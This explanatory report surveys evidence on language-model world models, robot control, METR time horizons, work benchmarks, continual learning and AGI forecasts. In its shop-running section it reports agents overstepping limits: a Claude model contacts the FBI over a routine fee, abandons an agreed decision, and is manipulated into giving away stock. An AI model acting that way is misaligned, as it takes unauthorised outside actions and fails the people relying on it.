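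A probe can also pick up information that the network never uses. To test for this, the team adjusted Othello-GPT's internal activity until the probe read one disc as the other colour, then let the network finish its calculation. If the network uses this internal board, its predicted moves should now be the legal moves for the altered position. They nearly always were, with an average of 0.12 wrong or missing moves per case, compared with 2.68 without the adjustment. The method also worked for positions that no legal game can reach.

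Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, later found that the network labels discs as "mine" or "yours" from the perspective of the player to move, rather than as black or white. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models, including Llama 2, on the game and recovered the board layout from all of them with up to 99% accuracy.

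### Good predictions without a good model

Legal moves alone are weak evidence of a world model. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each of which holds 1,000 discs. A program that chooses columns at random will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because the columns are rarely full.

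Researchers set a harder test with taxi rides in Manhattan. They turned each ride into a start, a destination and a list of directions such as "north" or "south-east", and trained transformers to predict the next direction. One network trained on shortest routes and another on random wandering. On new trips, 99% of the routes from each were valid. But the street map that the researchers reconstructed from the second network's routes had streets labelled north-west that ran east, and flyovers that don't exist. When software forced detours on the first network by replacing 1% of its turns with other legal turns, the share of valid routes fell from 99% to 69%.

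Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, then tried planetary orbits. Johannes Kepler worked out that planets move in ellipses, and Isaac Newton later explained why, with a force that depends on the two masses and the distance between them:

$$F\propto\frac{m_1m_2}{r^2}$$

Researchers trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems, and it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly. They then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet, and used software to search for the formula that best fitted its answers. A network that had learned Newton's law should have needed few examples to get this right. But the software found a different, absurd formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and three of the five left out distance.

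### Why the results differ

Othello-GPT seems to have learned a model of the board, unlike the taxi and orbit networks, which seem to rely on shortcuts. Two studies from 2026 largely reconcile these results.

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, searched the taxi networks for an internal map, using probes and edits like those used on Othello-GPT. The network trained on random wandering had an accurate map. When they changed the network's internal record of its position to a different intersection, its next turn was usually right for the new location. The network also represented the direction to the destination.

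| | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random wandering |
|---|---|---|
| Valid routes, no detours | 99% | 99% |
| Valid routes, 10% of turns replaced at random | 8% | 100% |
| Valid routes, 75% of turns replaced at random | 0% | 74% |
| Intersections the probe could reliably identify | 13% | 99.6% |

The wandering network failed because it lost track of its position, even though its map was good. It stores more than 4,500 intersections in a small part of its internal activity, so their representations overlap. On long journeys unlike those in training, the signal for the true position gets weaker, and the network can confuse that position with another intersection. When Beckmann and colleagues artificially strengthened the correct signal, the share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. Success on their hardest detour test rose only from 63% to 72%, so losing track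 of position may not be the only problem. The network trained on shortest routes never had a good map, so the original criticism still applies to it.

The orbit result has a different explanation. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins with a separate token for each, so the network had to learn from scratch which bins were neighbours. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, used plain numbers instead, and added small errors to the training positions so that the network would learn to recover from its own. They also varied how many past positions it could see. Newton's law needs only two:

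$$\vec r_{t+1}\approx 2\vec r_t-\vec r_{t-1}-\frac{GM\,\vec r_t}{\lVert\vec r_t\rVert^3}\,\Delta t^2$$

Here $\vec r_t$ is the planet's position at step $t$, $\Delta t$ is the time between steps, and $GM$ sets the strength of the sun's pull. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the third bends it towards the sun.

When the network was given two positions, a probe could read the force from it almost perfectly. When it was given 100, the probe could read the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly but the force less well. The same design can therefore produce something like Newton's model or something like Kepler's. The Kepler version also predicted orbits more accurately, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to small errors. This counts against the view that better prediction leads to deeper understanding, since the network that predicted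 better had the shallower model. Liu and colleagues had to know Newton's law to choose two positions and to know what to probe for.

Together, these studies suggest that a sequence predictor builds only as much of a world model as it needs to predict its training data. Random games and random wandering can lead almost anywhere, so a network has to keep track of the whole board or map. Tournament games and shortest routes are more predictable, and networks trained on them learn less about the board or map. Vafa and colleagues also found this in Othello, where forced unusual moves hardly affected the network trained on random games but made a network trained on championship games fail immediately.

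Language models train on far more varied data than any of these networks, including textbooks that state Newton's law. *From Tokens to States* (2026) cites evidence that Llama 2 represents places and dates in a simple, readable form. But a language model may have a representation and not use it consistently. In 2024, GPT-4 solved every seating puzzle that Vafa and colleagues gave it. Yet when two sets of clues allowed the same arrangements, it often gave different answers about which further clues could be true. Beckmann and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which language models formed representations from a prompt and then sometimes failed to use them. According to *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026), a few worked examples help models use such representations.

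### How a language model controls a robot

A vision-language-action model is a language model that takes in camera images and outputs robot movements. *HWAM* (2026) describes one such model, Google's RT-2 from 2023, which represented movements as tokens, as Gato had. RT-2 could also use what it had learned from the web about objects and instructions.

Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, describe a more elaborate system from the company Physical Intelligence. It starts from Gemma 3, an open Google model with 4 billion weights that pretraining has already taught to handle text and images. When a person asks the robot to clean the kitchen, the system works as follows:

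1. A planning model of the same design picks the next small job, such as opening the fridge door.
2. An image generator draws what the cameras should see shortly, for example the robot's hand on the fridge handle. Words rarely specify how to grip something, but a picture can.
3. The main model takes in the camera images, the positions of the robot's joints, the written job and the drawing.
4. A smaller network attached to it, with 860 million weights, produces a short sequence of movements.
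5. The robot carries out some of them, and the model looks again.

Good demonstrations by people are expensive, so the company also trained the model on failures and clumsy attempts. If a model imitated all of these, it would learn an average of good and bad technique. To prevent this, the company labelled each recording with its speed, its quality from 1 to 5 and any mistakes. In use, the prompt specifies fast, high-quality work without mistakes.

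This design combines ideas from both sides of the dispute over language models. Its core is a pretrained language model, as the scaling view would suggest, but it also has an image generator that helps the robot by predicting what should happen next. Ai and colleagues call this generator a world model, though LeCun would object to a world model that generates images.

### What the robots can do

Robots can now do some chores in unfamiliar places. *π0.5* (2025) reports that a Physical Intelligence model succeeded consistently in three real homes absent from its training data, where it put items in drawers, laundry in a basket and dishes in a sink. With a later model, π0.7, a robot for which the company had no laundry data folded a T-shirt. It did as well as expert operators controlling the same robot remotely for the first time. The people and the model used the same arms and cameras, so the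 hardware gave neither an advantage.

This progress is recent. In the same paper, Ai and colleagues write that earlier vision-language-action models often struggled even with instructions from their own training data unless developers trained them further on each task. π0.7 also got help with some new jobs. A person could talk it through loading a sweet potato into an air fryer, and the company could then train the planning model on those spoken instructions so the robot could do the job alone.

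Success rates vary so much between tests that quoting only one can be very misleading. *Rethinking Visual-Language-Action Model Scaling* (2026) compared several models on two sets of simulated tasks, after training each model further on 50 examples per task. π0.5 succeeded 96.9% of the time on LIBERO, which mostly involves objects on a table, but only 41.4% on RoboCasa, which simulates kitchens. On RoboCasa's tasks of picking things up and putting them somewhere else, it succeeded 21.5% of the time.

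General models may soon compete with models trained specially for robots. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, many robotics researchers wondered whether it would make specialised models obsolete, according to the Chinese news article *刚被判“死刑”的具身模型，被谷歌救了？* (易, 2026). The same week, DeepMind released a new specialised model, which *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) calls its most capable yet. A Spanish-language article with the same title (Blanco, 2026) reports that humanoid robots running the model succeeded 96% of the time on a Mercedes-Benz production line, where they gathered car parts into kits and sorted mixed metal brackets.

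A robot's jobs vary more in a home than in a factory, which can give it the same few every day. Even a robot with a 96% chance of success at each step will often fail at a long chore. If tidying a kitchen takes ten steps and the robot can't retry any of them, it will finish only about 66% of the time (0.96¹⁰). It will do much better if it can notice and correct mistakes such as dropping a fork, but it can't undo others, such as breaking a glass.

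### V-JEPA 2 and Genie 3

Developers can also build a world model first and have a robot or program plan with it. V-JEPA 2, Meta's video-trained system described earlier, predicts an abstract summary of the next scene rather than an image. In the two laboratories new to it, it picked up and moved unfamiliar objects in 65% to 80% of attempts, depending on the object. For these tasks, though, researchers gave it photographs of the intermediate steps, such as the object in the gripper, while π0.7 generates its own. V-JEPA 2 also predicts only a short way ahead before it acts and checks the result. 蒋 (2026), in *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进*, a Chinese feature on world models, notes that V-JEPA 2's summaries have not yet been shown to be rich enough for planning in open surroundings.

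Genie 3, which DeepMind introduced in 2025, turns a description, such as a snowy mountain at dusk, into video that a user can move through. It produces 24 frames a second and responds to the user's controls. The scene stays coherent for a few minutes, and for about a minute Genie 3 can reproduce details that have gone out of view. Users and AI agents can walk, jump or make it rain, but the publication Transformer reports that they can't take more complex actions. World Labs, which makes a similar product, says that such systems show "what a viewer would see, not what is". For example, a generated city may look perfect from above but become incoherent when someone tries to drive through it.

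It is hard to say whether Genie 3 or V-JEPA 2 is more faithful to the physical world, because they do such different jobs. Genie 3 simulates for much longer and in far more detail, but a convincing picture of a falling glass can still have the physics wrong. V-JEPA 2 can ignore the pattern on the glass as long as its predictions let a robot grasp it. Its developers compared it with Cosmos, a video-generating model from Nvidia, on the same robot arm. V-JEPA 2 took about 16 seconds to plan each action, compared with about four minutes for Cosmos, and was better at handling objects. This supports LeCun's view that predicting every pixel is wasteful, at least for planning simple movements.

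DeepMind's Dreamer 4 is an agent with a built-in world model. It learned from recordings of people playing the video game Minecraft, then practised in its own predictions until it could find diamonds, which takes thousands of actions. Danijar Hafner, who led the project, reportedly said that the framework for solving robotics now exists and that what remains is data, computing power and deployment. That remaining work is substantial, because Minecraft is made of blocks that obey simple rules, and a robot can't collect millions of hours of experience in people's kitchens.

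### Learning to drive

A writer for Transformer needed 50 hours of supervised driving to qualify for a licence in Florida. Waymo's system has driven more than 200 million miles on roads and billions more in simulation. At an average of 30 miles an hour, 50 hours is 1,500 miles, so Waymo's system has had over 130,000 times as much practice on real roads alone.

This ratio greatly exaggerates the difference in learning ability. Most of those miles come from Waymo's taxi service, which carries passengers because the system can already drive. When Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, it had driven about 20 million miles, which lowers the ratio to about 13,000. Waymo also has to prove that its cars are safe, while a teenager only has to pass a test. The United States has about one road death per 80 million miles. By a standard statistical rule, a company needs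 to drive about three times that distance, or 240 million miles, without a death to be 95% confident that its cars have a lower death rate.

The teenager also starts with an advantage. By 17, a person has spent about 100,000 waking hours seeing, moving and judging distances, with a brain that evolution shaped for these tasks. A network that starts from random weights has to learn all of that from its driving data. A fairer comparison would be with a network that learns about the world from video and text before it learns to drive. Waymo's researchers took this approach in 2024 with EMMA, an experimental driving model built on Google's Gemini.

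Waymo's system needed far more driving than a person does, and these corrections can't fully close the gap. This counts against such systems under Chollet's definition, which is based on how efficiently a system learns. But Waymo's cars already carry passengers without a driver, so the gap doesn't show that machines can't drive well. It is also weak evidence about language models, since the system that drove most of those miles isn't one.

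### Whether physical skill is part of general capability

Morris et al. and Hendrycks et al. both leave physical skills out of their definitions, so a model could meet either one without being able to do any physical task. Gubrud's original definition is harder to meet because it covers industrial and military work. OpenAI's charter doesn't make clear whether its definition includes jobs such as cooking, nursing and building.

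People who exclude physical skill from the definition of general capability can point to Stephen Hawking, as the *Nature* comment did. But a paralysed person can still work out how to get a sofa through a doorway, and a model that can't do this lacks some understanding, whether or not it has a body. Hendrycks and colleagues test some of this understanding through vision tasks, on which GPT-5 got less than half marks. Vision errors also accounted for most of the wrong answers on Google's *Humanity's First Exam*. A definition that excludes physical skill should therefore still require a model to understand how physical objects behave.

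If general capability doesn't have to include physical skill, the case against language models is weaker, but much of it survives. LeCun's point about how much children learn by watching would then matter mainly for desk work that depends on physical understanding, such as engineering. The orbit study applies more widely, because a model of the economy or of a disease could also predict familiar cases well without capturing their causes, and then give bad advice when someone changes the conditions. Transformer reports that supporters of world models similarly argue that language models are unreliable at long office tasks, such as launching a product in a new market, because they have a poor grasp of cause and effect.

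Two researchers whom 蒋 quotes think a good model of the physical world would not be enough for general capability either. Josh Tenenbaum of MIT says people also model other people's minds and switch between several models to suit the task, and he doubts that larger world models would reproduce this. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute thinks current AI lacks a sense of what it does and doesn't know, and she worries that "world model" has become a label for everything AI still can't do. Hafner disagrees and thinks a system that can represent the rules of how the world works is already very close to AGI.

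## Whether the models can do long work and learn from it

Most paid work consists of linked steps, and a mistake in one can spoil the rest. An accountant who enters an invoice twice in March has to notice the mistake before it reaches the tax return. A good accountant also gets better at the job, for instance by learning which client always forgets to send receipts. Language models can now carry out much longer tasks than they could in early 2025, but they normally learn nothing lasting from doing them, because their weights stay the same after release.

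### How METR measures a time horizon

METR measures a task's length by how long a skilled person takes to complete it. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*.

1. People with relevant expertise do the tasks while METR times them. The tasks range from picking the right file out of a list, which takes seconds, to speeding up a program with custom code for a graphics chip, which takes about eight hours.
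2. A model, run as an agent, attempts the same tasks.
3. Software fits a curve to the results, giving the model's chance of success at each length of task.
4. The length at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's time horizon.

The curve can be written as

$$p(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{b}}$$

Here $t$ is the human time for a task, $h$ is the horizon and $b$ sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. Suppose a model solves 16 of 20 tasks that take people 15 minutes, 10 of 20 that take an hour and 4 of 20 that take four hours. A curve with $h$ = 1 hour and $b$ = 1 fits these results exactly, so the model's horizon is one hour of human time, though the model may need only a few minutes.

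| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Best model in METR's first study | March 2025 | about 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Best public models, on new and harder tasks | November 2026 | up to 27 hours |

In METR's original data, the horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025 (METR, 2026). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) now puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months.

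METR needed the harder tasks because the old ones had become too easy. Its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says that most of the old tasks took people eight hours or less, so they could no longer distinguish the best models well. The 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 had a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. For this reason, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, advises against taking the estimate literally.

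The speed of improvement is more certain than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a systematic error in those times as large as the differences between individual people would make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. Some doublings are also harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for models. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

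### What a 27-hour horizon leaves out

Few employers would accept a worker who failed half the time. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reports that GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success but only 25 minutes at 80%. A curve through those two points has $b$ ≈ 0.8 and reaches 99% at about 30 seconds. If success falls off equally steeply for a model with a 27-hour horizon, that model is 80% reliable on tasks of about five hours and 99% reliable on tasks of about six minutes. The six-minute figure is a crude extrapolation, since one faulty task in a hundred would be enough to throw it off.

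The tasks are also mostly software tasks with answers that a computer can check. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes people sharing the chart as a sign that AI may soon replace much of the knowledge workforce, but results from programming are limited evidence for that. Epoch AI likewise found evidence of faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, and warned that the faster progress might not extend to work that is harder to check.

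METR has started to test judgement too. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of them useful. The models also graded philosophical arguments worse than people did. But METR rates the newest models' designs "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year ago.

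Results from inside the AI companies look much less impressive than METR's. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced an automated "research intern" for well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Yet the company's agents finished only 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks in October. Their success depended heavily on the kind of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that they also failed 75% of complex programming tasks on inference, the software that runs finished models. The gap with METR's results is even wider at an 80% success rate, where Naam's ratios imply a horizon of about 12 minutes inside OpenAI and 9 minutes inside Google.

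Part of the explanation may be that METR's horizons are mostly based on how long tasks take people new to the material, while OpenAI's researchers know their own systems. In METR's 2025 study, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in METR's own code as the staff who maintained it. Dividing 27 hours by 5 to 18 gives 1.5 to 5.4 hours, which is about where OpenAI's agents succeed half the time. The contractor comparison covered only a handful of tasks, so this is suggestive at best. It also doesn't explain Naam's much shorter horizons at 80% success. Some of the delegated tasks may have been impossible, an objection Naam discusses. If a quarter of them were, no agent could succeed on 80%.

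### Tests on paid work

GDPval, which OpenAI introduced in September 2025, uses assignments from 44 occupations, such as a legal brief, an engineering drawing or a nursing care plan. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the assignments from their own work, and a typical one takes a person about seven hours. Other professionals compare the model's work with a human expert's without knowing which is which. In the original study (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of the time. OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026. *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (EconoTimes, 2026) points out that OpenAI gave no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra.

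The Remote Labor Index, published a month after GDPval, made AI look far weaker. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, including animations, architectural plans and video games. The average project had taken 29 hours and cost over $600. Judges decided whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version in place of the freelancer's. The best agent, Manus, passed on 2.5% of projects. Nearly half of the failures involved poor quality and over a third involved incomplete work. In some cases, a house looked different from one picture to the next.

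These results came within weeks of each other, so progress can't explain the difference. GDPval tasks come with the background material and require one piece of work, usually a document. The freelance projects were longer, many needed visual judgement, and a single missing file could make the delivery useless. GDPval is better evidence of how models handle assignments that a manager has already defined, while the Remote Labor Index is better evidence of what happens when they are given a whole project. The 2.5% figure is now more than a year old and is weak evidence about current models.

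More recent tests show the same split. On OSWorld 2.0, in which a model operates ordinary computer programs, GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% and took about 40 minutes a task, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. But agents rarely met professional standards on a new benchmark from the company Scale AI (Dunham, 2026, *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds*). On GDPx, a November 2026 test covering fields such as chip design, law and quantitative trading, the best model scored 12% (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026, *GDPx*). Its makers deliberately chose work at the limit of what models can do, so the score doesn't estimate how much ordinary work models can take over.

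### Running a small shop

Running a shop is a useful test because the work is open-ended, and the owner has to order stock, set prices and deal with the results of last week's decisions. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Backlund and Petersson of the start-up Andon Labs gave models $500 and a simulated vending machine to run, with a fee of $2 a day. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended with an average of $2,218, while the one human who tried it made $844. But its worst run ended below $500. In another, it treated the business as closed and reported the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a cybercrime. Such breakdowns did not tend to start when the model's context filled up, so running out of memory was probably not the main cause.

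Anthropic and Andon Labs then had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in spring 2025, with people doing the physical work. Claude found suppliers for unusual requests, but the shop lost money. Claude turned down $100 for drinks that cost $15, and sold metal cubes for less than it had paid. An employee questioned giving staff discounts when nearly all the customers were staff. Claude agreed and announced that the discounts would end, but it was offering them again within days.

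By December 2025, newer Claude models with stock records, customer records and fixed purchasing procedures had nearly eliminated the weeks in which the shop lost money on its sales. They were still easy to manipulate, and reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* persuaded one to give away its stock, including a PlayStation. Negele and colleagues wrote that month that Claude could not reliably run a small vending business, and that Gemini 2.5 Pro failed in peculiar ways at selling T-shirts online. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 made about $8,000 over a year in a harder version of the simulation, in which Andon Labs estimated that a good player could make $63,000.

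### Why the weights stay fixed

Claude had reached the right conclusion in one conversation, but the discounts came back because that conversation had not changed its weights. Van Duijn and colleagues describe language models as memory-less functions. A model that gets the same prompt a thousand times will be no better at answering it the last time than the first.

Companies have practical reasons for keeping a model's weights fixed after release. Millions of people use the same copy of the weights, so anything the model learned from one user would reach everyone, including that user's secrets or mistakes. Companies also test a model before releasing it, and the results would no longer apply if the weights kept changing.

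A deeper technical problem is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new material destroys what a network had already learned. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described it in 1989. They trained a small network to add one to other numbers and then to add two, and the second round of training quickly ruined its ability to add one.

A network with two weights is enough to show why. Its output is

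$$y=w_1x_1+w_2x_2$$

Suppose a network that outputs $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ should learn that inputs (1, 1) give 2 and inputs (1, 0) give 0. If it has learned the first fact with both weights equal to 1, training on the second fact alone lowers $w_1$ to 0 and doesn't change $w_2$, because $x_2$ is 0. The second answer is now right, but the first has fallen from 2 to 1. Weights of 0 and 2 would get both right, and the network would find them if it trained on both facts together. So the usual remedy is to mix old material in with the new, which takes a lot of compute when the old material is trillions of tokens.

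### Substitutes for learning

Developers have found several ways to give a model the benefit of experience without changing its weights in use.

| Method | Where the lesson is kept | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Long context | In the prompt, as a record of everything so far | The model may overlook what matters |
| Written notes | In files that the agent writes and rereads | The agent must know what to write down |
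| Retrieval | In a searchable store of documents | The search must find the right passage |
| Retraining | In the weights of the next model | It takes months and rarely suits one employer |

A long context is the simplest of these, and leading models can take in a million tokens or more, but they don't necessarily use all that text well. In *NoLiMa* (2025), Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues hid a sentence in a long text and asked questions that shared no key words with it. For example, a model might read that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House and have to say who has been to Dresden. GPT-4o's score fell from 99.3% on short texts to 69.7% at 32,000 tokens, and most of the other models scored less than half as well as they had on short texts. Newer models are better at this, but the difficulty helps explain why developers also use notes and retrieval.

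Notes work well for facts and rules. GPT-6 Astra's shorthand for the ARC games, described earlier, let it carry what it had worked out from one move to the next. An office agent could keep similar notes on a client's habits. In retrieval, software converts each stored passage and the current question into lists of numbers that reflect their meaning, then puts the passages that match the question most closely into the prompt. Retrieval would help little if the agent didn't realise that a past case was relevant, or described it in a way that made it hard to find.

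Models do learn through retraining, but slowly. Companies release new models every few months, trained partly on what went wrong with the old ones, and skills such as programming have improved greatly this way. Retraining helps much less when a model doing an accountant's job needs to learn about one client's receipts by next week.

### Updating the weights in use

Researchers are also trying to let models learn in the ordinary sense. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) had a model read a passage, write its own study notes and train on them. The model then answered questions about the passage without seeing it again. It got 32.7% right before any training and 33.5% after training on the passage alone. Training on its notes raised this to 39.7%, and reinforcement learning that rewarded useful notes raised it to 47%, slightly above the score with notes from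 the much larger GPT-4.1. But as the model studied more passages, it gradually forgot the earlier ones.

Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) reduced forgetting in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*. Their model has a large bank of memory slots and uses only a few for each token. To teach it a fact, they changed only the slots that the model used much more for that fact than for ordinary text. After the model learned new facts, its score on older questions fell by 11%. The score fell by 89% when they trained all the weights, and by 71% with LoRA, a popular method that trains a small number of added weights.

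Two papers from 2026 go further. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) uses one copy of a model to teach another. The teacher sees a worked example in its prompt, and the student, which doesn't see it, is trained to respond in the same way. This moves what the model picked up in context into its weights, and models learned several skills in a row with little loss of the earlier ones. In *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026), Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues kept training a model while it worked on a single hard problem. The model produced programs for graphics chips that ran up to twice as fast as the best earlier ones, for a few hundred dollars a problem. This is a narrow kind of learning on the job, since the aim was one excellent answer and the model did not need to be good at anything else afterwards.

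### An engineering gap or a different kind of learning

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026 that continual learning may not be much of a barrier. He argued that broad training and a long context will give models most of the ability they need, and that researchers may well supply the rest within a year or two. The growth in time horizons supports him, because models went from one-hour tasks to 27-hour tasks without learning anything lasting from any of them. An agent can also read a company's entire codebase in minutes, which gives it some of the knowledge that a new employee takes months to acquire.

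Patel had argued the opposite in a 2025 essay, *Why I Don't Think AGI Is Right Around the Corner*, using the example of a saxophone lesson. A student tries to play and does badly, so the teacher sends the student away and writes instructions for the next one, who has never touched a saxophone. No student will learn to play well just by reading instructions, however good they become. If much of a job is like this, better notes won't be enough. Silver and Sutton's call for agents that learn from a continuous stream of experience rests on a similar view.

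The saxophone analogy overstates the problem for office work, because a language model has already had a great deal of practice in training. It is more like an accomplished musician reading notes about an unfamiliar hall than like a beginner. But METR's contractors were accomplished too, and they still took at least five times as long as the people who knew the code. Some of what those people knew was surely in documents, or could have been. The rest, such as a sense of which part of the program is likely to be at fault, is harder to write down.

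The self-distillation result makes the sharp division between the two views less convincing, since it turns one kind of learning into the other with standard training methods. But so far researchers have shown this only for a few skills or a modest set of facts, mostly in fairly small models. A job would require thousands of such updates over months, some based on bad advice or on experience that later proves misleading. GDPval and METR's tasks can't measure progress on this because every task starts afresh. A better test would keep an agent in one job for six months alongside a new hire and compare how much each improved.

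## What forecasters and surveyed researchers have expected

No one has run such a test yet, so people usually ask experts what they expect instead. The most quoted answer comes from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025), which surveyed its community for a report on the future of AI research and got 475 responses. Of those who answered the question on AGI, 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce it.

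### What the AAAI question covered

The question was about current AI approaches in general, but people often cite this result as a judgment on language models, as in The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*.

It is also unclear what respondents took "scaling up" and "current" to mean. As with LeCun's remark about scaling, the claim is modest if it covers only a larger GPT-4 with the same training, and much stronger if it also covers reinforcement learning, tools and long written reasoning. Both readings were reasonable, because OpenAI released its first reasoning model only in September 2024, while the AAAI panel was at work. Progress since then fits the narrow reading well, because most of OpenAI's gains between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 came after pretraining. The broad reading could still be right, but it looks less plausible than it did in early 2025.

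The 76% figure also depends on who answered. Two thirds of respondents worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research, and about a fifth were students. Respondents chose which topics to answer questions on. About 55% chose reasoning, and 31% chose robots and other systems with bodies. If the share who chose AGI was in that range, the 76% represents between 110 and 200 people.

Some 62% of AAAI's respondents thought that symbolic techniques, such as logic programs, would have to make up at least half of any system that reached human-level reasoning. Half looks too high for mathematics, where language models reached gold-medal level in July 2025 by writing proofs in ordinary English. Francesca Rossi, who led the study, gave reasons for the respondents' view in IBM's *Beyond big models*, arguing that neural networks recognise statistical patterns without understanding concepts, and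 that AGI, if it ever comes, will combine these networks with structured reasoning.

### Why two medians lie 69 years apart

The AAAI question didn't include a date, but Katja Grace and colleagues at the research project AI Impacts have been asking about dates since 2016. In October 2023, they surveyed 2,778 researchers for the *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). One question was when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which they call high-level machine intelligence. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) gives results from the earlier surveys.

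| Survey | Who answered | Even odds by |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Authors from two leading conferences | 2058 |
| 2019 | New respondents | 2060 |
| 2019 | People from the 2016 survey, asked again | 2076 (previously 2062) |
| 2022 | About 700 authors from two venues | 2060 |
| 2023 | 2,778 authors from six venues | 2047 |

Expected dates have moved later as well as earlier. Researchers surveyed in both 2016 and 2019, the year GPT-2 came out, moved their expected date 14 years later. The big shift toward earlier dates came between 2022 and 2023, after the release of ChatGPT.

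Grace and colleagues also asked when all labour would be fully automated. The median answer was 2116 in the 2023 survey, down from 2164 the year before. Sarma and colleagues attribute the gap between 2047 and 2116 to full automation requiring machines to be in actual use. But Grace and colleagues defined an occupation as fully automatable once machines could do it better and more cheaply, and they told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption. Read literally, that wording implies that a machine that can do every task can do every job, so the two dates should nearly coincide.

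Grace and colleagues could not say what caused the gap, but suggested that the wording might be responsible. Different people answered the two questions, so no respondent had to reconcile one answer with the other. Respondents asked about whole occupations may also think of patients, juries and trade unions, regardless of the instructions. According to Sarma and colleagues, a different framing can shift the answer by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same.

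Converting probabilities into median dates then widens the difference. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. The analysts fit a curve to each person's answers and combine the curves. In 2023 the combined probability of high-level machine intelligence reached 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047, a rise of two points a year. For full automation it reached 10% in 2037 and 50% in 2116, or about half a point a year. On the steeper curve, a group that is five points less confident gives a median two and a half years later. On the flatter curve, the same difference in confidence moves the median ten years later. The two groups were only ten years apart at the 10% mark, so a good part of the 69-year gap between the medians reflects a moderate difference in confidence about a distant period.

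AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024, with more than 1,000 researchers. Their median date for AI solving a famous open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI solution to one of those, the Navier–Stokes problem on fluid flow, though formal validation could take several years. Two months later, Claude helped to prove another, the Riemann hypothesis. In a newer survey, more than half of the researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*). That preference is not a forecast, since someone could hold it while doubting that AGI is near.

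### Forecasts against the record

Predictions about mathematics were the furthest off, but others were wrong too. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compared forecasts, including his own, with 18 months of progress up to October 2026. He had argued in March 2025 that AGI might well arrive by 2030.

| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
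| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | Todd: 32% by end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% at end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (contest programming) | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help | Most forecasters: 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
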